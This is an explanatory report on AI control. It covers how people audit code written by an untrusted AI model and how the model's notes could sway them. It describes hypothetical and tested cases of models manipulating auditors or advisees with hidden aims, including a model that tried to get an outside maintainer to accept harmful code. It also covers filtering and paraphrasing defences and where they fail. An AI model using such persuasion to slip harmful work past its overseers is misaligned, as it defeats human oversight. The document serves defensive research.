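# Limiting how an untrusted AI model can influence the people who audit it

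## How people audit the work of an AI model they do not trust

AI control is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers assume that a model is trying to cause harm and study how developers can still use it safely. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes it as developing protocols for systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue aims their developers did not intend. Some of these protocols detect or prevent unsafe actions, and others limit what the model can access.

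An *untrusted* model is a capable model whose developer cannot rule out that it is working against the developer's aims. It may be perfectly well behaved, but the developer lacks the evidence to be sure. A *trusted* model is a weaker model that the developer judges very unlikely to act against the developer on purpose.

An obvious safeguard is to have a person, the *auditor*, inspect the untrusted model's work and decide whether to accept it. But the model can also explain its work to the auditor, answer questions and argue for its choices, and a capable model may do all of this very well. A developer therefore has to decide how much of this the auditor should see, and in what form.

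### Why use a model like that at all

People audit the work of an AI model they do not trust mostly because the model does so much of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also acknowledges rare cases of misalignment in today's models.

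A developer in that position cannot easily return all the work to a weaker model, and it cannot prove that the strong one is safe either. Testing before release helps, but it can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Anyone relying on those evaluations would have trusted the model too much. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

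### Why human audits are scarce

The everyday practice most like such an audit is code review, in which one programmer checks another's proposed change before it enters the shared software. Reviewers were already busy before AI agents arrived, and they are busier now. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier. In the same group, 47% reported an increase in reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, and 19% reported a decrease.

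AI already does much of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic still describes human code review as "a new bottleneck". Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded developers are the first to turn to it. When the reviewer and the author are versions of the same model, a developer that cannot vouch for the author also has little reason to rely on the reviewer.

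*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the imbalance in economic terms, with code becoming cheaper to produce while reviewers' attention stays as scarce as it was. Public records also suggest a shortage of review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes in popular open-source projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes, and AI alone had reviewed most of the rest. By their counts, a human took part in reviewing only about 16%. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the shortage of human attention was not specific to AI-written code.

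The example from here on is an imaginary company. Its coding agents, AI models that write and edit software largely on their own, submit 2,000 changes a week, each with a note. Twelve auditors review ten changes each, for a total of 120, or 6%. The other 1,880 enter the codebase after automated checks only. If each auditor spends six to ten hours on review, as Newman and colleagues' median respondent does, each change gets 36 minutes to an hour. Auditing every change at that pace would take 200 auditors.

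If the company selects changes to audit at random, a single harmful change has a 6% chance of being audited. If the agents submit ten harmful changes in the same week, there is a 46% chance that at least one is audited. Each audit therefore matters for much more than the one change being inspected. When an auditor recognises a harmful change, the company has a reason to stop the agents and review everything else they have submitted. The company loses that opportunity if the model persuades the auditor that the change is harmless.

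### One change from task to verdict

Suppose that for one of the 2,000 changes, an agent has to stop a program from charging customers twice when a connection drops. It edits four files, adds some tests and submits the result with a two-paragraph note.

The company then chooses which 120 changes people will review. It might draw them all at random, or reserve some places for the changes that could do the most damage, such as changes to billing. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to spend effort on an AI-written change depended on whether it came with a clear rationale, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who answered for it. Those criteria are reasonable for colleagues' work, but an untrusted model writes its own rationale, so a company that ranks changes by rationale lets the model's words affect which ones people look at. Ranking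 them by the list of files the agent edited is safer.

An auditor opens the change, reads the edited code, runs the tests and compares the result with the task. In ordinary code review, as Newman and colleagues describe it, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Auditors of an untrusted model do the same, but besides checking whether the code works, they check whether it does anything the task did not call for. Reviewers often go easier on a colleague with a good record, but these auditors can't do that for the model. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get.

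Our auditor can accept the billing change into the company's software, reject it and send it back, or escalate it to somebody with more time, more expertise or the authority to halt the agent. Escalating is the right choice when the auditor cannot explain why some part of the change is there. But it takes up a second person's time, and auditors will feel pressure to avoid it. In the same survey, 42% of developers reported more pressure to review quickly than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% reported less.

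### The work and the words about it

The *work product* is everything the agent was asked to make, which here means the edited code and the tests. A *message* is anything the agent tells people about that work. An auditor can check a work product directly, by running it or reading it line by line, whereas a message is the agent's own account of the work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared messages with code for 23,247 changes by coding agents. In 1.7% of them, the message clearly did not match the code. They also sorted a smaller set of full and partial mismatches by type, and the most common type, at 45%, was a message that described changes the agent had never made.

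At that rate, our company would get 34 mismatched notes a week, and about two of them would turn up in the 120 audits. This estimate is rough because the scoring method missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators marked in a validation sample, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. A mismatch also doesn't imply bad intent, since some of these notes were leftover templates or placeholders on unfinished work. Project maintainers accepted only 28% of the mismatched changes, against 80% of the others, which suggests that crude mismatches do not fool many people. A note can also be accurate but omit what the auditor most needed to know, and this sort of comparison may well miss the omission.

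Messages reach an auditor by several routes, which together make up the *channel*. The most obvious is the cover note. The model may also give explanations, either with the work or on demand, and some of these are inside the work product itself, such as code comments, which do nothing when the program runs and exist only for human readers. In other kinds of work, the product is harder to separate from the messages. A written data analysis, for example, is both the product and an argument for its own conclusions. Other routes are replies to the auditor's questions and requests for approval, wider access or an exemption from some check. Requests can also go to people outside the company. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model tried to persuade an outside software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

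An untrusted model can influence reviewers through two routes that are easy to overlook. Some developers told Newman and colleagues about human authors who just passed review comments to their agents and passed the answers back, so a reply from a colleague may have been written by the model. Reviewers also use AI to understand what they are reviewing, as did 79% of respondents to one part of the same survey. If that AI is the same untrusted model, its summary gives it another way to influence the reviewer.

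### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

*Influence* is the change that the model's messages cause in an auditor's decision. A company could in principle measure it by showing the billing change to one group of auditors with the model's note and to a similar group without it. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second accept the billing change, the note's influence is 20 percentage points. That influence improves the auditors' decisions only if the billing change is sound.

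*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "influence" as its broadest term, covering coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works by irresistible incentives such as threats, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances. Persuasion, which concerns an auditor most, is influence that a person can at least in theory resist. *Rational persuasion* shapes beliefs or behaviour by offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, but much manipulation involves no falsehood.

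El-Sayed and colleagues also explain why conversation with an AI system deserves particular care. The system can adapt its approach to the person's replies, and over a long exchange it can shift their view in steps too small to notice. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats relationship-seeking as a separate capability from deception and persuasion. A model has far more opportunity for all of this over months of replies to the same auditor than in a single cover note.

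Suppose, as an invented example, that AI agents submit ten harmful code changes in a week and auditors check a random 6% of all changes. If the auditors read only the code and recognise eight in ten of the harmful changes they check, the company has a 39% chance of catching at least one. If they also read the agents' notes, and the notes are persuasive enough to cut recognition to four in ten, the chance falls to 22% for the same amount of auditing.

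El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between manipulation and good reasons, though important in theory, is "hard to sustain in practice", because many exchanges contain both. This makes it hard to block only the manipulation. Suppose the agent's note on the billing change reads: "This follows the approach the payments team approved last month, and all the tests pass." The reference to the payments team's approval may tempt an auditor to look less closely. But the auditor can also use it to find comparable code, and deleting the sentence would remove that help too.

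Screening out a model's misleading messages before an audit can require doing the audit itself. Suppose the model writes in its note that no customer can now be charged twice. That is a relevant fact if true and a misrepresentation if false, and the only way to find out is to check the code, which is the auditor's job. A screener who doesn't check the code has to go by surface features, many of which honest messages share with misleading ones. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, even an AI adviser that only warned people about manipulation made honest AI advice less successful, by 8.6 percentage points.

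An auditor who hears only true and relevant things about a change can still reach the wrong verdict. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone is persuaded for sound reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. It therefore makes sense to measure influence as a whole before asking how much of it was manipulation.

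### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can restrict the channel, or the auditor's dealings with the model, in four main ways:

- *Filtering* removes parts of a message before an auditor sees it, and *paraphrasing*, its close relative, restates the message in other words while trying to keep the meaning.
- An *intermediary* is a trusted model that passes on, summarises or comments on the untrusted model's messages.
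- *Rotation* changes which auditor sees which model or project, so that nobody has long contact with it.
- *Blinding* withholds from auditors facts that could bias their judgement, such as who or what produced the work, or which answer somebody expects.

Each restriction has a *usefulness cost*, which is the time, accuracy and help the developer loses because of it. Notes seem to save reviewers time. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that better-structured notes from coding agents were associated with faster responses and shorter reviews, but it cautions that simpler changes or better code might explain the pattern. If doing without notes added ten minutes to every audit, our twelve auditors would get through between 94 and 103 changes a week instead of 120 in the same working hours.

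## How far a model's words move the people who read them

Auditors work more slowly without an agent's notes, and the other restrictions have drawbacks too, so it matters how much influence there is to remove. The closest evidence comes from data analysts working with a coding agent, people asking a chatbot for advice, and survey participants discussing politics with one, none of whom were auditing. A model's words influenced all three groups, but how much varied greatly with the kind of decision.

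### An agent with a hidden preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with a randomised trial of 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to extend a subsidised advice service to all its farms or discontinue it.

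Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions before making a recommendation, and a competent person could have defended either option in all four. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms, whether to cover only the enrolled farms or the full membership, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board wanted a gain of only about 3% to 4% before it would pay for a rollout.

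For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to lie, alter data or conceal awkward results, and it could abandon the option if the data clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the option picked by the coin 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had made no difference. The rate ranged from 81% for the decision on which farms to cover to 92% for the decision on how to measure output. On average, analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, so the agent's influence was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Roughly seven in ten decisions would therefore have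 gone the other way if the coin had landed on its other side.

Those 72 points are the difference between the effects of two agents that pushed for opposite decisions. An auditor's employer would want to compare reading the agent's messages with not reading them, and that difference would probably be smaller. If analysts would have split evenly on a decision without the agent, the agent moved them from 50% to 86%, or 36 points.

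The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation, but this view influenced analysts much less and may not have influenced them at all. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it did not. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The agent's view also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

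By then, though, the analysts had an estimate that the agent had helped to produce, and the board's threshold largely determined what they would recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An auditor's verdict similarly depends on smaller decisions, such as which files to read closely and how much testing is enough. A company that checked only whether the agent had argued its auditors out of a final verdict could miss most of the agent's influence.

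### People who had already made up their minds

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent gave its position before the analysts did on 77% of the decisions, and that on 39% the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom volunteered why a competent person might choose differently. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

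In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before hearing the agent's. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of the plan in a one-line reply.

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of disagreement at 53 points, compared with 72 across all decisions, so forming a view first may offer some protection. But nobody assigned analysts to give their views early, and those who did may have had firmer opinions. If the coin split the 38 cases about evenly, each side of the comparison had only around twenty.

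### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the chat. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were about as confident in the result (71 on a scale of 100) as those who had gone against it at least once (73).

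The 15% is easy to overinterpret because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who find an argument convincing can give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Either way, a company could not use explanations like these to check whether its auditors were thinking for themselves. Turner similarly says that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

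Cornelißen describes several limitations. The researchers used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis work. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which companies don't normally do. But without those instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so it had strong leanings anyway. Agreement among auditors who read notes from the same model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

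### What the agent did for the analysts

The analysts who used the agent seem to have done better work than those who did not. Of the 61 professionals the researchers recruited, 11 chose to do the task without AI. Graders who reviewed the work blind found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with it (6%). The median analyst took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

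Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that wide, even with so few people. But the researchers randomised only what the agent favoured. Each analyst chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 11 who didn't use it may have been less comfortable with modern tools or less invested in the task, and would then have made more mistakes with or without help. They may also have been unusually confident in their own skills. If that confidence was justified, the comparison understates how much the agent helped. Settling this would require a study that randomises who gets the agent.

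Even if the agent caused the whole improvement, it both wrote code and argued for particular choices, and the trial did not separate the effects of the two. A company that restricts its agents' messages still gets their code. The comparison is therefore a good argument for keeping the agent, but a much weaker one against restricting its messages.

### Advice towards a worse option

In Anthropic's trial, both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by deferring to the agent. People who follow an agent on 86% of such choices won't necessarily accept its mistakes at the same rate. Auditors often face choices where one option is wrong. For example, if a change to the billing system lets somebody steal from customers, an auditor should not accept it, however good the accompanying note is.

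Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied deliberately bad advice in a randomised experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the experiment. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each problem came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants gave ratings before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics.

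Consulting a misaligned adviser raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by about five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Still, between 76% and 87% of participants called the misaligned advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of scenario, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral adviser. If a company asked its auditors whether a model's notes were useful, their answers could be nearly the same whether or not the model was misleading them.

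These participants dealt with imagined situations and had no code to run. Auditors can do more to protect themselves. Still, Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that people follow AI advice even when it makes a difference.

### How much comes from sheer volume

A company could also let the model make its case but limit it to a few sentences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested something close to this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

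To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and took roughly the top tenth. They also recruited elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later they coached the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI was still more persuasive than every group.

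| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | – | about 10 |
| AI without limits | – | about 14 |

Without limits on length or pace, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began in less than a second. The coached debaters wrote an average of 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

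Limiting the model to short messages removed two-thirds of its claims but only 4.2 of the roughly 14 points of persuasive effect, leaving about 70% of the effect. A company that imposed the same limit on an untrusted model would still have a model about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

The limit also combined shorter messages with a delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much shorter messages would have achieved alone. The two changes would matter differently in an audit. Auditors read a cover note at their own pace, so slowing down the model that wrote it doesn't help them. A delay could matter only in live exchanges, when an auditor asks a question and gets six paragraphs back at once.

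Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of information explains much of the AI's advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 study of what makes AI persuasive had found that supplying information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes, and that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders. The reason for this strong correlation is unclear. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or more claims may raise the chance that a particular person finds one convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

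Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05). An auditor can do better by checking the claims, if there is time. In the imaginary company, an auditor with 36 minutes to audit a change could spend three minutes on each of 12 claims, or less than one minute on each of 37, but either would leave no time to read the code.

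### Whether expertise protects people

Auditors would normally know more about the work they audit than a survey participant knows about policy. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) gives some reason to think this helps. In that study, 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while they used the same AI agent to work through a real company's hiring assessment. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

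Anthropic's trial is less encouraging. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent. The trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it had only 50 analysts and 90% of them rated themselves proficient or expert. Both results may also be right, because expertise helps people notice errors, and a choice between two defensible options contains no error to notice. An auditor who knows the billing system well should be good at spotting a broken calculation in it, but may be no better than anyone else at resisting a one-sided case for leaving part of it unexamined.

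In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

Research from before today's chatbots also gives reasons to doubt that expertise protects people from influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it, though six is a very small group. In another experiment, researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The listed price influenced the agents' judgement as strongly as the students'. Psychologists call this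 influence *anchoring*. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it.

### Whether a warning protects people

There is less evidence on warnings, and it covers only mild ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. That fits with Anthropic's trial, where the analysts knew they were talking to an AI.

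An auditor of an untrusted model knows the more alarming fact that the model may be working against the company. The analysts had no reason to suspect that, and none of them guessed that the agent's position had been chosen for it. Sabour and colleagues' advisers also hid their aims. These experiments may therefore overstate how far a forewarned auditor would follow a model's advice. But in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, honest advice became less successful when an AI adviser warned people about manipulation. Auditors may also stop taking the warning seriously after reading several hundred honest notes in a row.

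Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. These are good ideas when the developer trusts the model, but they would make an untrusted model responsible for limiting its own influence. Cornelißen recommends that people write down which way they lean before they consult the agent, and a company can enforce a version of this by showing auditors the code before the note. Judging by the analysts who had already taken a side, this might reduce the model's influence but would not eliminate it.

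### Whether auditors would react the same way

Sceptics argue that effects that are large in the laboratory may be small in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons for this themselves. Outside a paid study, few people will spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's case for a policy. Most already have opinions and little attention to spare, and they may never encounter a persuasive AI. The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

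These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will easily swing elections. They are much less reassuring about auditors, whom Hackenburg and colleagues mention as people a misaligned model might try to persuade. The company pays auditors to read carefully, and unless it restricts the channel, they see a note from the model with every change. They are also unlikely to have a settled opinion about code they have never seen. It hardly matters that the effect of persuasion fades, because an auditor gives a verdict within the hour.

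Other doubts apply to auditors at least as strongly as to anyone else, the most important being that auditors can check what the model tells them. An auditor can run the billing code and see whether it charges a customer twice, whereas someone reading an argument about tax policy can't test the policy that way. In Anthropic's trial, the agent's direct influence was weakest when the analysts had a number to compare with a threshold. A failed test should similarly limit the model's influence on an auditor. The model's words would then have the most influence where no test settles the matter, such as when an auditor must decide whether an unexplained function is harmless or worth another half hour of investigation.

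Auditors also have more at stake than the participants in most of these experiments, who faced no consequences for being wrong. One of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did involve real money, with participants deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7. The influence therefore extends to actions, but giving away pennies is much less consequential than approving a change that could drive away an employer's customers. Responsibility for the outcome probably makes auditors more careful, but the pressure to review quickly, which many of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said had grown, works against that.

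Auditors who work with a model every day could become more or less easily persuaded by it. They might come to rely on it because it has been right so often, or learn to discount its habitual exaggerations. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the persuasive effect.

All this leaves a wide range of plausible effects. The imaginary company's chance of catching at least one harmful change fell from 39% to 22% when its auditors recognized four in ten such changes instead of eight in ten. The largest shift in Sabour and colleagues' experiment is close to that drop in recognition. If being able to run the code protected auditors from three-quarters of the drop in recognition, the company's chance would fall only to 35%.

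## Filtering and paraphrasing the model's messages

A company that wants to reduce the model's influence on auditors could try to remove the misleading sentences from its notes, but finding them would require auditing the code. Sorting sentences by kind is much easier. Without opening any files, a reader can tell that "I edited four files" reports an action and "this is the cleaner solution" gives an opinion.

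A filter that uses this distinction could work in six steps:

1. Split the message into checkable facts, pointers to evidence, explanation, argument and appeals to the reader.
2. Decide which of these the auditor will see.
3. Put the facts and pointers into fixed fields.
4. Reword whatever else passes.
5. Check that the rewording kept the meaning.
6. Keep the original on record.

Nobody seems to have tested the six steps together. Researchers have studied several of them separately, though, and some of the results are discouraging.

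Our imaginary company would have to do this for 120 notes a week and for the code comments, so a trusted model would probably do most of the work. The untrusted model's text might also influence the trusted model, which is a separate problem.

### One honest note

Suppose the agent's note on the billing change is completely honest and reads as follows:

> This change stops double charges when a connection drops. Each payment now carries an ID number, and the server refuses a second charge with the same number. I edited four files and added six tests, and all the tests pass. This follows the approach the payments team approved last month. The server deletes ID numbers after 24 hours, so a customer who reconnects later than that could still pay twice, though this should be rare. Locking the account during payment would also have worked, but ID numbers are the cleaner solution. Thank you for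 your careful comments on my last change. I know your queue is long, so I kept this one small.

The filter might sort it like this:

| Part of the note | Kind | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Four files, six new tests, all tests pass | Checkable facts | The same figures from the company's own systems |
| The payments team's approval | Pointer to evidence | A link to the approval |
| How the ID numbers work, and the 24-hour limit | Explanation | A reworded version, after reading the code |
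| ID numbers are cleaner than locking the account | Argument | Nothing, unless the auditor asks |
| The thanks, the long queue, the small change | Appeals to the reader | Nothing |

The opening sentence is hard to classify because it is phrased as a fact, but the auditor still has to find out whether the change stops double charges. The filter replaces it with the task as the company originally wrote it.

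The company's own systems record which files the agent edited and whether the tests passed, so the auditor can get these facts without relying on the agent. The agent's account is still worth comparing with these records, because the most common mismatch Gong and colleagues found was a message describing changes the agent had never made.

A link is useful to an auditor only if it leads to something the agent could not have written or edited. Suppose the payments team approved ID numbers for refunds and never discussed new payments. An auditor would learn this by following the link, but not from the agent's sentence about the approval.

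Without the argument, the auditor doesn't see the comparison with locking the account, which might save ten minutes of wondering why the agent didn't do that. But the auditor's job is to decide whether this change is safe to accept, and a change can be safe without being the best solution. The thanks and the remark about the queue would be welcome from a colleague, but they don't help anyone judge the code.

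### Fixed fields

After sorting, the auditor sees the message as a form with fields for the task, the files, the tests, the evidence cited, how the change works and its known limits. The last two fields hold the agent's explanation. The company can cap their length, although Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that short messages keep most of the persuasive effect of longer ones.

The main advantage of a form is that it makes gaps visible. A free-form note that leaves out a change's known limits looks the same as a note about a change that has none. On a form, an empty field for known limits looks like an omission, and the auditor can ask about it. If the agent fills in "none", the company at least has a definite statement to compare with later findings.

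### Rewording the explanation

A careful paraphrase of the explanation would be: "Each payment has an ID number, and the server refuses a second charge with the same number. It deletes the numbers after 24 hours, so a customer who reconnects after that could pay twice. The agent expects this to be rare." A less careful one would be "Each payment has a unique ID number, which prevents double charges." The second version is shorter and reads better, but it omits the risk of a double charge after 24 hours, which the auditor most needed to know about.

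Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases sounded noticeably more or less certain than the original. Across all the rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The models did better on sentences from radiology reports, but still changed the certainty of roughly a quarter to two-fifths of them.

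When Belem and colleagues instructed the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the degree of certainty, the share of altered paraphrases fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, but an auditor misled by one note isn't helped by an opposite error in a note someone else reads. If the company's filter did as well as this, and each of the 120 notes contained one important statement, about 23 statements a week would reach auditors sounding more certain than the agent had made them.

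The distortion increased when the models always chose the most likely next word. In radiology, it also increased with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. A company setting up a filter should therefore always paraphrase the original message, never an earlier paraphrase. Switching to a larger model may not help, since the larger versions that Belem and colleagues tried were not consistently better.

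Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only the grammar. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarising video transcripts tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt more than formal ones. A phrase such as "though this should be rare" could easily disappear.

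Summaries can also turn a restricted finding into a general one, as *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes. In the billing example, "the server refused duplicate charges in six tests" might become "the server refuses duplicate charges". An auditor who reads the general version has less reason to ask which cases weren't tested.

Rewording can make a weak note more impressive. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people write paragraphs about politics, with and without AI help, and asked other people to rate the writers without knowing which paragraphs had AI help. With AI, the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The gain was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unusually unsure, and only 2.6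 points for those who had already sounded confident. If the same is true of notes from coding agents, a filter would tend to add the most confidence to the hesitant ones. This would be a problem because hesitation is a useful sign that something may be wrong with the change.

### Rules a program can check

"Reword this neutrally" is a natural instruction to give a filter, but it's hard to tell whether a model has obeyed it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined this problem in an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. They coded 17,930 conversation turns and compared the agent's behavior with its instructions.

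The agent mostly followed the rules that anyone could check by counting. It kept replies to one or two sentences, as instructed, 72% of the time and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It did much worse on rules about manner. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, despite being told not to be overly agreeable, and challenged them in 1.2% of its turns, despite being told to ask gently challenging questions. It had challenged people at a rate of 1.1% under an earlier version of the instructions that never mentioned challenge, so the added instruction seems to have made no difference.

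An agent may break a rule even when compliance can be checked. The earlier instructions told the agent to ask one question at a time, but it asked several in 39% of its turns. They also required at least 15 responses from the participant per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. The agent kept to the length limit in 82% of replies early in a session and in 62% after the fifteenth turn. It ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. Nepal and colleagues' main recommendation, which applies whatever the model, is to write rules that somebody can verify and then verify them. For instance, they suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per turn.

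Our company could do the same with "neutral". Its rules might be that a rewording never addresses the reader as "you", never uses words such as "clean", "safe" or "robust", and contains every number in the original. A short program can check these rules. If a rewording breaks one, the company can discard it and ask for another, since nobody is waiting for a reply as they would be in a live conversation.

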